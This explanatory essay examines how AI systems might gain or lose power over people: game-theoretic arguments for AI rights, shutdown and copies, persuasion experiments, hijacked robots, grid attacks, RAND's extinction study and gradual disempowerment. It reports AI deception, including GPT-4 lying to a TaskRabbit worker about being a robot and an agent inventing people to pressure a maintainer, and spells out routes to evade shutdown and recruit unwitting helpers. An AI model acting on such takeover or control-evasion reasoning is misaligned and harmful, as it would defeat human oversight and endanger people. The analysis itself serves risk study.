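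Salib and Goldstein think the law could help. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them or their property, as corporations already can. Their aim is to protect people, so the proposal doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious. Goldstein posted a version of the paper in August 2024, and the *Virginia Law Review* published the final one in June 2026.

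They begin with AI systems under present law, which treats them as property. A company that finds its system pursuing the wrong goal can delete or retrain it, and the police and courts will back the company. For a system with its own goal, deletion and retraining are both forms of attack, so it has a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these invented payoffs:

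| | People attack | People leave the machines alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Machines attack** | 1,000 each | Machines 5,000, people 0 |
| **Machines leave people alone** | Machines 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The machines score more by attacking, whatever people do. They get 1,000 instead of 0 if people attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if people don't. The same is true for people, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

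Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be deleted would not reliably solve the problem. It makes the machines better off only by making people worse off, so the machines would expect people to take it back. With slightly different payoffs, it could not work even if people kept their word. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up at least 1,000 to keep the machines from attacking. That would leave people with at most 2,999, less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the machines alone.

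Trade can benefit both sides. The machines might supply a vaccine in return for computing time, then repeat the trade the following week. In the model, each trade is worth 3 points to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. A contract not to start a war would be useless, because there might be no court left afterwards to enforce it. Courts can enforce small contracts, and the prospect of many more such contracts gives both sides a reason to keep the peace.

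Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade can make people less likely to fight. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But trade doesn't always prevent war. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. The evidence also may not apply to machines, because none of these groups could replace the others' workers with copies of its own.

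### Objections to the proposal

The model leaves out that distant gains are usually worth less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including this would generally just mean more trades were needed, but sometimes no number of trades would be enough. If the two sides made one trade a week and valued next year's gains 5% less than this year's, even an endless series would be worth only about 3,200 points today, and attacking would still gain more. With one trade a day, the series would be worth about 22,000. The proposal therefore works only if trade is frequent or valuable enough, which is plausible for systems that could sign millions of contracts.

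A harder objection to answer is that the model counts the gains from an attack only once but counts the gains from trade in every round. A hectare seized by machines would also keep producing. If it yielded 1,000 points a year under their control and only 10 through trade with its owner, the advantage of seizing it would grow every year, so more rounds of trade couldn't close the gap. Trade can close it only if people's work is worth more to the machines than the resources that keep people alive.

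Salib and Goldstein recognise that whether machines would gain by fighting people may depend on which resource is scarce. If chips are what limits the machines, people are useful workers, because they don't need advanced chips to live. If energy is the limit, people use up what the machines need most. In that case, they write, the AI would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark." They hope that very capable machines would overcome an energy shortage by inventing something like fusion power. Such machines might also find a way to make more chips, which would give them less reason to hire people.

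Even if trade is worth more than war, peace depends on what each side expects the other to do. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 5,100 points and the other payoffs stay the same. If the machines think there is a probability q that people will attack, they compare:

- Trading: (1 − q) × 5,100
- Attacking: (1 − q) × 5,000 + q × 1,000

Attacking is better once q is above about 9%. If trade is worth 6,000, the threshold rises to 50%. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant the rights early, while AI systems are still weak, to show that people intend to keep the peace. A powerful system might still have reason to question whether voters would keep those rights in place after the first serious accident.

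Rights could also make a system more dangerous. If it could own property, it could buy computers, weapons and political influence, then attack once it no longer needed to trade. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights would make matters worse only if the system began with moderate power and the rights then made it so powerful that it had nothing to fear or gain from people. A weaker system would remain under control, and a much stronger one would win with or without rights.

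To prevent a system from crossing that line, they would deny AI systems the right to improve or copy themselves freely, or to keep their activities private. Systems that broke the rules could lose money or the right to trade, and the penalties could be severe even before any harm occurred. A system that owned something would then have a reason to obey, while one that already expected to be deleted would have nothing more to lose. But the rules would also slow the machines' pursuit of their goals, so more ambitious systems would gain more by escaping the rules.

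The model also treats all AI systems as one player. If thousands of systems had different goals, most could profit from trade while one with little to sell decided to attack. The others might help people stop it, since a war would ruin their trade too. They would be less likely to help if they expected people to respond to the attack by shutting down every AI system.

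## Whether machines need robot bodies to gain control

Software can't guard a gate or carry a spare part, so some people conclude that an AI system without a body could never win a conflict with humans. They argue that humans could ignore what it wrote or unplug the computer it ran on.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an AI system can affect the physical world without a robot body, by getting people to act or by operating equipment that computers already control. How much it can do depends on what its connections to people and equipment allow and who supervises them.

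### Ignoring it or unplugging it

A shopkeeper can refuse to use a chatbot. But if her bank's software freezes her account and the bank's staff accept the decision, ignoring the software won't help her pay the rent.

Unplugging the system is a better answer. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that it often works, since engineers can disconnect a model that runs on known computers. In July, Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents by locking them out. Unplugging works only if people notice the problem in time, know which computers are involved, can reach them all and can manage without the system.

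Copies make this harder. Suppose a system runs in 20 data centres, one surviving copy is enough for it to continue, and the staff at each centre have a 95% chance of stopping it in time. The chance that they stop every copy is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

This assumes that each centre succeeds or fails separately, but one order from a cloud company might stop all the copies at once. The largest models also need expensive chips, so they can run unnoticed in fewer places than an ordinary virus can.

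People who depend on a system may be reluctant to turn it off, even if the off switch works. If a city's ambulance service relied on the system, people could die the afternoon it was turned off, while leaving it on might seem safe for another day. The city could avoid this by keeping a separate dispatch system and staff who practised using it. Even then, a shutdown doesn't undo what the system has already done. For example, a lorry driver who has received a forged delivery order from it will still set off.

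### Getting people to do the work

An AI system that needed a door opened could try to persuade someone to open it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested AI's persuasiveness in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026). In four experiments, persuaders tried to change the minds of 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

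The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard, including prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recruits | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
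| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points, but its lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Persuaders who made more factual claims generally changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

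In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted people again in September, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

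This fading would matter a great deal if a system needed people's loyalty for years, though the system might keep their support by talking to them every day. It would matter much less if the system only needed a technician to plug in one cable. But the experiments are weak evidence that a system could persuade the technician, because he could lose his job or go to prison, while the participants had volunteered to chat with a stranger and could lose at most a pound.

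He could also report the request. Suppose that 1% of the technicians a system approaches agree to help, 10% report it and the rest do nothing. If it approaches them one at a time, the chance that someone agrees before anyone reports it is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10) ≈ 9%

If a machine wrote to 1,000 technicians at once, about 10 would probably help and about 100 would report the request. Persuasion would therefore be most useful for requests that looked innocent. One person might buy a part, another deliver it and a third install it, each thinking it was an ordinary job.

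Safety tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 produced a small example of this kind of deception. With some help from a researcher, the model messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to get help with a puzzle that websites use to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. More recently, in the British tests, the agent that invented several people to press a software maintainer failed because the maintainer refused.

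AI can change strangers' opinions in writing, and has occasionally tricked someone into doing a small task. No one yet knows whether it could secretly recruit, pay and keep enough helpers to take power. An AI system with money could hire people as easily as any other anonymous client, but large payments to strangers would leave records that banks and the police could check.

### Power, water and factories

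Computers open circuit breakers, run pumps and control factory machines, so an intruder in the right network can operate heavy equipment without a robot. Human hackers did this in December 2015, when they broke into three Ukrainian electricity distributors, opened breakers remotely and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Several years earlier, a program called Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz by changing their speed.

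The Ukrainian attack also showed the limits of remote control. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. Manual controls work even when the intruder still controls the network, provided there are enough people to operate them.

Suppose a company has 20 repair crews, and each needs an hour and a half to reach and restore a substation. If an intruder opens the breakers at 60 substations, each crew has three to visit, so the work takes four and a half hours. If the intruder opens them at 600, it takes 45 hours, not counting rest. An AI system that could attack many sites at once might overwhelm the crews even if human hackers could do the same thing at any one site. Repairs would take far longer if it also destroyed large transformers.

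An isolated network is harder to attack because it has no connection to the internet. The network at Natanz was isolated, but Stuxnet still caused damage there, probably after someone carried it in on a memory stick. The attackers needed a person to bring the program inside, knowingly or not. They also had to work out most of the attack in advance, since they couldn't count on sending the program new instructions once it was inside.

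Local staff can notice a strange noise or smell that a distant intruder can't hide. Stuxnet sent operators normal-looking readings, which made it harder for them to see the cause of the damage. Some protections work even if nobody notices a problem. For example, a spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the control computer does.

These safeguards become weaker if companies stop employing people who know how to use them, or if failures spread. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how a communications failure can prolong itself by delaying repairs. They also warn that a failure won't necessarily spread between connected services, because spare capacity and independent operators can contain it.

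Causing a blackout is also very different from gaining control. Data centres need electricity too, and their backup generators eventually run out of fuel. An AI system might gain more by threatening a blackout than by causing one, but the threat would be much weaker if people could restore the power by hand.

Software can therefore cause physical damage, and AI agents can now do some of the hacking this requires, as the Hugging Face incident showed. But running a country's grid against the wishes of its engineers would be much harder than breaking into a company that stores data, because the AI system would have to keep control of many sites at once and respond as people disconnected them. A captured factory would also soon stop if nobody delivered materials or cleared jammed machines.

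### Robots built for other purposes

An AI system might not need to build an army if it could take over robots that people had already bought. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving hostile AI. The attacker might be a government using AI, or an AI system that nobody controlled.

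In one imagined attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks, while other vehicles block the roads and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of the country's container shipping. The scenario leaves out how the attacker would get and load the explosives, which might require helpers or good robot hands.

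The figure of "millions" may also mislead, because the paper's estimate combines mobile robots, driverless vehicles and drones, most of which can't open a door or pick up a tool. A software update can change how a robot behaves, but it can't add arms. Cars are a more serious worry because they are already heavy and fast enough to kill.

Vermeer and colleagues think robots will do more good than harm in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce the risks "if properly applied." They are much less confident about robots that can move freely, handle objects skilfully and carry enough computing power to run an AI system as capable as a person. They think a large population of such robots could make the whole country vulnerable, and want governments to set up the necessary institutions before the robots arrive.

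Some proposed safeguards are physical. A gardening robot could have a low top speed, and a care robot could have a weak grip. If the motor itself sets the limit, hijacking the software won't remove it. The general rule would be to give each robot only the abilities its job requires, so that a hijacker would gain little by taking it over.

Other safeguards depend on communications. Robots might accept updates only while plugged in at an authorised charging station. This would stop an intruder from sending them an update wirelessly, but if the intruder had tampered with the manufacturer's own update, every robot would receive it the next time it charged. The paper also suggests a secure wireless link through which authorised people could take control of a misbehaving robot in an emergency, but an attacker who captured the link could use it to take control too.

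Vermeer and colleagues admit that nearly every restriction has an economic cost, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. Bans would also be hard to enforce, because makers could follow the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, and inspectors would have a huge number of machines to check.

### What hackers have done to humanoids

The condition that companies apply existing practices properly is hard to meet. In September 2025, two security researchers disclosed a flaw in several robots from the Chinese company Unitree, including two humanoids. A nearby attacker could take complete control of one robot, and that robot could then take over others within wireless range. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes this as the first known major public attack method for a commercial humanoid.

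In the same month, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) reported in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* that Unitree's G1 humanoid had serious encryption weaknesses and sent data, including sound and images, to outside servers without the user's explicit consent. He works for a robot security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but researchers from the security firm Darknavy also found a flaw in the G1, which let them take control of it by radio. According to heise's *39C3*, Unitree replied that it could fix that flaw only in its next generation of hardware.

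*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes a demonstration in which Darknavy's researchers hijacked a Unitree humanoid in front of a reporter. After about a minute, the robot stopped responding to its controller, then rushed at the reporter swinging its fist. A robotics engineer said that makers often leave remote access open for developers because many of their customers are researchers who want to change the software. Carmakers usually close such access before they sell a car.

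At the GEEKCon security contest in Shanghai, researchers hijacked a humanoid robot with spoken commands, and it then infected a second robot over short-range wireless. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* reports that they controlled the second robot within minutes. It was offline at the time, as OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* also reports, so keeping a robot off the internet isn't enough to protect it from an infected robot nearby.

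Infection of this kind could spread quickly inside one building. If every hijacked robot took over another every five minutes, an infection that started with one robot would reach all 200 vulnerable robots in a warehouse after eight doublings, or about 40 minutes. But short-range wireless wouldn't reach a warehouse in the next town unless someone moved an infected robot there. A malicious update from the manufacturer is the greater danger because it could reach both warehouses.

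These demonstrations show that skilled people can hijack some commercial humanoids and spread an infection from one to another, but not that an AI system could take over thousands and use them for anything complicated. A hijacked robot still has a short battery life and clumsy hands. Mayoral-Vilches also quotes a review that found no major publicly documented cyberattack on humanoids up to that time, though criminals had little reason to try when so few humanoids were at work.

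### An exercise with a robot insurgency

Another RAND team studied how the American government might respond to a large attack. For *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four two-hour exercises over two months, starting in spring 2025. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four sessions, and researchers from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. The participants played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president.

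The scenario begins with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the participants learn that AI agents carried out the attack without human control. The agents have spread around the world and started taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

Participants most wanted to know who was behind the attack, because the possible answers called for opposite responses. If China had launched it, they would prepare for war around Taiwan. If the AI agents had acted alone, they would need China's help to shut down networks. A government that wrongly blamed China might therefore start a war with the country whose help it most needed.

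Participants judged the government's ability to shut down machines to be poor. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was even possible. They would also need help from the companies that made the machines, some of them abroad. Some participants wanted shutdown switches physically built into the machines, in case the software was compromised. In two sessions, participants discussed the security and civil rights problems of putting such switches in so many products.

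Smith and colleagues report that participants also wanted manual backups, communications the agents could not have compromised, and a response plan written before any crisis. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once AI agents had spread as widely as in the scenario. Participants considered options ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which would presumably also destroy electronics that people needed. Some suggested that the public might destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that the public would wreck what was needed for recovery.

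The exercises don't show how likely such an attack is, because the researchers wrote it into the scenario. They also let the scenario's AI agents spread everywhere within a week without explaining how. But the complaints about preparation don't depend on those assumptions, because a government with no list of vulnerable systems and no way to reach their makers would struggle against human hackers too.

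### What a robot body would add

An AI system with no body has to persuade someone to carry a program into a plant isolated from outside networks or to turn a valve by hand. If it controlled a robot in the building, it could act even if people refused. The robot would have to be quite skilful, however. Vermeer and colleagues point out that someone who hacks a Roomba can do far less harm than someone who hacks a humanoid robot.

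Robots could also physically stop people from using safeguards. If an intruder shuts down the pumps at a waterworks through the network, staff can walk over and start them by hand, but not if twenty robots are blocking the door. Robots could also keep engineers away from a data centre's power supply, so that the engineers would need force to get past them and shut the computers down.

That fight would have disadvantages for the AI system too. A program can run in several countries at once and leave few signs of where it is, but people can see a robot at a door and send the police there. A hijacked robot does have an advantage over a deceived worker, who may learn the truth and go home. The robot will stay at the door until its battery runs out, its software changes or someone removes it.

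## Whether machines could do without people

A robot will eventually need a new battery. At present, people mine the metals for that battery, ship it and usually fit it. Machines that killed or drove away their maintainers would stop working soon after they had won, like the robots in *R.U.R.*, which wear out and can't make more of themselves. To stay in charge, machines would need to power, repair and reproduce themselves without human labour.

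### What one robot and one data centre need

If a warehouse humanoid's knee motor burns out, a technician can fit a spare. Making the spare takes copper wire, bearings, a circuit board and strong magnets. The magnets usually contain neodymium, most of which comes from mines and refineries in China. The chips on the circuit board come from factories whose machines have to be installed and serviced by specialist engineers. The most advanced of these machines, which print circuits onto silicon, have around 100,000 parts each. Ships, ports and lorries connect these places.

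A data centre has fewer moving parts but depends on the same suppliers, and its chips fail often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about eight times a day. Software restarted it almost every time but could not replace a broken chip.

| What machines need | What machines already do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
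| Electricity | Balance supply and demand on the grid | Repair lines and transformers, maintain and refuel power stations |
| Metals | Drive lorries and drills at some large mines | Maintain the lorries, clear blockages, build new mines |
| Chips | Carry silicon wafers between the steps of production | Install and service the production machines |
| Robots | Cut metal, weld, fit simple parts | Thread cables, assemble awkward parts, find faults |
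| Transport | Move containers at some ports, drive on some roads | Secure cargo, load odd shapes, repair vehicles and ships |

Most of the work in the last column takes good hands, which robots still lack.

Some factories can partly do without people. Fanuc, a Japanese company, has long had robots building other robots in a plant that can run unsupervised for up to about a month. But people have to supply it with parts from elsewhere and come back to fix what has broken.

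Some machines would keep running for a while if people disappeared. A coal-fired power station might have fuel for some weeks, and a nuclear reactor usually runs for 18 to 24 months between refuellings, though neither would run that long without maintenance. Solar panels can work for 25 years, but the equipment that converts their current often fails sooner. A data centre with its own panels and a store of spare parts might therefore last for years, though the number of working servers would keep falling. If 5% of them failed each year and nothing replaced them, about half would be left after 14 years.

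Michael Dyer described to Live Science a scenario that shows how this dependence could end. Robots at a power station refuse to cut power to a robot factory. People then order the lorries to stop delivering materials to the factory, but the drivers are robots too.

Dyer's robots have removed two of the ways people could stop the factory, and the table suggests how many more they would have to remove. People could still stop supplying lorry tyres, chips or fuel for the power station. Each human job that a robot takes over removes one of these options, even if the company bought the robot only to save on wages.

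### RAND's study of extinction

Michael Vermeer, who led the RAND paper on hijacked robots, also led a study of whether AI could kill everyone, which he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove it. They examined only whether an AI system could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try, and they counted only complete extinction.

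Vermeer's team examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet. In the nuclear scenario, an AI system launches all of the world's warheads, of which there are more than 12,000. The team expected some people to survive. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or make all farmland radioactive, and even fires in the places with the most to burn would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs did.

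Disease was a more plausible threat. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would still leave several hundred thousand alive:

8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000

Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill 99.99995% of people to leave only about 4,000. His team judged that a combination of diseases could probably come close to killing everyone, but that some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI system would have to reach those too.

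The team did not think speeding up ordinary climate change would kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic people make in a year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

The hypothesis therefore partly failed. Vermeer concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but not impossible, and that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. An AI system would need all four of the following:

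- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to support it

The system would need the last of these because society would collapse before everyone was dead. To reach an island after the ports had closed, for example, it would need fuel, working vehicles and someone or something to repair those vehicles.

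How long the machines would have to last depends on the method. If they used diseases, they would have to last long enough to find the survivors. Greenhouse gases would keep heating the planet after the machines had stopped, so the system would need to survive only until it had made enough of them. Machines' dependence on people therefore protects us less against a system that would act even if it were destroyed along with everyone else. The agents at Hugging Face that volunteered to end their own runs show that a system need not put its own survival first.

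According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report concludes that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to and gave it access to critical systems. Even the failed attempts in Vermeer's scenarios would kill billions of people.

### A machine in no hurry

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on threats to humanity, replied that RAND had studied the wrong event. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. When German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died and a country of 9 million surrendered:

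1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%

An AI system might likewise win by showing that resistance was hopeless. Once in control, the Observatory argued, it could cause human extinction by any method and over any length of time, if that was its goal at all. The Observatory also objected that RAND had no reason to assume a system cleverer than people would choose one of three methods people had thought of.

This reply weakens the argument from self-sufficiency, because a system that controlled people could make them maintain it. It could also order them to build the robots that would later replace them, so it would not have to do without people until those robots were ready.

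The Dutch example also shows what could go wrong for the system in the meantime. In September 1944 about 30,000 Dutch railway workers went on strike to hinder the occupying army, but the Germans kept their military trains running with their own railwaymen. An AI system without capable robots would have no such replacements, so it would have to keep its human workers frightened, deceived or content for as long as it needed them. Germany also lost control of the Netherlands after five years because other countries defeated it. A system that controlled the whole world would face no foreign army, but the Observatory still had to assume that people could never win back control.

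According to the Observatory, the full RAND report also said that capable robots would have to be widespread before an AI system could carry out the disease scenario. The Observatory thought the system could hire or persuade people to do the work instead. That might work for the early steps, when the jobs could look innocent, but it is unlikely to work for hunting down the last survivors.

### How many robots there are

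The number of robots in use gives a rough idea of how far machines are from replacing human workers. About 5 million industrial robots were at work at the end of 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). That was 9% more than a year earlier and more than twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, including 354,000 in China. The federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029.

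Nearly all of these are programmable arms that stay where someone installed them. In figures published in November, the International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts 152 robots for every 10,000 people working in manufacturing. South Korea, the most automated country, has 1,066 for every 10,000. Even there, the count of workers leaves out the miners, electricians and lorry drivers that factories rely on. Companies also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, most often to move goods.

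Humanoids are far rarer. In its first count, the federation found that about 7,000 were sold worldwide in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). The federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said that many were doing no productive work, because research institutions had bought them or companies were using them to collect training data. Carmakers typically had between a few and a few dozen in each plant.

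Sales have risen steeply since then, though market research firms give different figures for the first half of 2026 (聯合新聞網, *IDC上半年全球人形機器人出貨量近2.5萬台*, 2026; The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026; WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026).

| Research firm | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
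| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 750,000 in 2030 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | over 50,000 in 2026 |
| Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 | about 60,000 in 2026, half a million by 2030 |

The firms disagree even about single companies. Counterpoint credits Agibot, the largest maker, with about 9,700 robots, while Smart Analytics Global credits it with 8,400. Bank of America's forecasts are higher than any in the table, at 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. None of these figures measures how much human work the robots have replaced, because a shipped robot may be standing in a showroom.

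### How long it would take to build a billion

A billion robots would be about one for every eight people. To get there from 5 million, the number would have to grow 200-fold, which takes about 7.6 doublings:

log₂(1,000,000,000 ÷ 5,000,000) = log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6

At 2025's growth rate of 9% a year, this would take about 61 years. The humanoid forecasts imply faster growth from a much lower start. If IDC's forecast for 2030 is right, humanoid sales will roughly double each year until then. If they kept doubling after that, the total number ever sold would pass a billion in 2040, though many of the early robots would have worn out by then. Nobody in the industry is forecasting this, and sales of new products rarely double for fourteen years in a row.

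Some researchers expect much faster growth once robots can build robots. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, describe a feedback loop in which robots build factories, the factories build more robots, and those robots build more factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, another edition of their work, sets out the three stages they expect:

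1. AI systems direct human workers.
2. AI-directed robots replace those workers, so the factories run by themselves.
3. Very small machines build almost any structure that physics allows.

The first stage needs no robots. A fitter might wear a camera and an earpiece while an AI system told him which bolt to turn. *The Industrial Explosion* argues that such advice could make ordinary manual workers about as productive as today's best, or more so. This stage could come quickly because it requires only better software, although regulation and people's willingness to adapt would affect the pace. Machines would depend on people most during this stage, while people built the factories that would later end that dependence.

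In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues from American industrial data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Estimates of this kind depend mostly on how much new equipment the existing equipment can make. If a billion dollars' worth of machines can make another billion dollars' worth in a year, beyond replacing what wears out, the stock doubles in a year. If they can make only $200 million worth a year, doubling takes nearly four years.

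Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to accelerate, because producers learn as they produce. They think the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. The effect on the time needed to reach a billion is large:

| How the number of robots grows | Time from 5 million to 1 billion |
|---|---|
| 9% a year, as in 2025 | 61 years |
| Doubling every year | 7.6 years |
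| Doubling in the first year, with the growth rate doubling after every five doublings | 6.3 years |
| Doubling in the first year, with the growth rate doubling after every doubling | 2 years |

Every row except the top one assumes that robots already do everything in the supply chain. Today's 5 million robots could not start this process because most are fixed arms.

Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times might eventually fall to days or weeks. On the LessWrong copy of *The Industrial Explosion*, a reader objects that a self-copying factory powered by solar panels could probably not double so fast. A panel takes roughly a year at a sunny site to produce as much energy as went into making it. If machines spent all their solar power on making more panels, the supply would double in about eight months:

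ln 2 × 1 year ≈ 0.69 years

They would also need energy to build the robots and the factory, so the real time would be longer. Better panels would shorten it, and fossil fuels or nuclear power could avoid the limit for a while, but the limit would apply however clever the machines were. Another reader questions the rate of learning, which Davidson and Hadshar take from past industries. It might be different for a superintelligence.

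The slowest-growing input limits how fast robots could multiply. If robots could make every part of themselves except one chip, and the factories that made the chip grew by 5% a year, the number of robots would soon grow by 5% a year too. Mining can also limit growth, because new mines often take more than a decade to open. But much of that time goes to permits and financing, which machines already in control might ignore.

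Faster growth would give people less time to react. If the growth took 61 years, governments would have many chances to notice how few jobs still required a person, but if it took two years, a parliament might still be debating the first bill by the end.

### Whether people could do without machines

People and machines also depend on each other, as Samuel Butler saw in 1863. Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote in a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, "Darwin among the Machines", that machines were evolving much faster than animals and that people already spent their lives feeding and mending them. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs were to people, and thought the machines would probably treat people kindly because machines needed human help to reproduce.

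Butler then called for people to destroy every machine at once. He wrote that if anyone objected that this was no longer possible, the objection proved that human servitude had already begun. The letter is partly a joke about Darwin's theory, but the objection he imagined would be much harder to dismiss today. By common estimates, nearly half the world's population eats food grown with factory-made fertiliser. Humanity could survive without machines, as it did for most of its history, but billions of people would starve.

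For now, AI systems could not last without people, but people could do without AI. Banks, hospitals and power companies ran without language models until a few years ago, and most of the people who ran them are still working. People could switch off every AI system, though doing so would be very expensive and some people would die.

This advantage can shrink even if no robots are built, because skills disappear when nobody uses them. If 4% of the people who can run a power grid by hand retire each year and nobody trains replacements, half will be gone after 17 years. Companies have little reason to pay for the training, because they may never need it.

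### Succession

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, looked forward to machines taking over. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described intelligent machines as humanity's children, who would inherit its culture and go much further while people made way for them, as parents do. In *Robot* (1999), he suggested that taxes on fully automated companies could pay everyone a pension from birth, though he expected machines that spread into space to outgrow human control.

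In Moravec's account of succession, machines take over without a revolt because people build them and willingly hand over control. He likens the machines to children, but most people have not chosen to create them, as parents usually choose to have children. Pensioners would also depend on the machines to keep paying them after the machines no longer needed people.

Kevin Warwick, then a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that machines would become more intelligent than people and that a takeover would then be almost inevitable. He expected companies to automate to save money, and armies to give their robots more and more independence for fear of falling behind. He also argued that machines that changed themselves in ways that made them want to survive would be harder to switch off.

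Some of Warwick's evidence was poor. He suggested that the chess computer Deep Blue had deliberately let Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match. Publicity for the book promised robots with the brain power of cats within five years and robots more intelligent than people in ten to fifty years, a period that runs until 2047. His arguments about companies and armies don't depend on the mistake about Deep Blue or the failed prediction about cats.

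John Durant, who reviewed the book for the New Statesman, answered that people use machines, not the other way round. That was true in 1997, but it is less obviously true of a fitter who spends the day following a machine's instructions through an earpiece. Two Russian reviewers, V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva, pointed out that people could use other machines to fight any that rebelled. That would be harder if all the machines ran copies of one model, as most of the agents at Hugging Face did.

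### How control could pass without a revolt

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. Governments, companies and cultural institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and newspapers need writers and readers. If AI can fill these roles better or more cheaply, the institutions will have less reason to take account of what people want.

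Automation might weaken people's leverage over their government by changing where its taxes come from. Suppose a government collects 80% of its revenue from people's wages and spending. If a tenth of its citizens stop working in protest, it loses about 8% of its revenue, enough to make it negotiate. If automated companies later supply 90% of the revenue, the same protest costs it about 1%. The protesters still have the same legal rights, but the government can ignore them with little loss of revenue.

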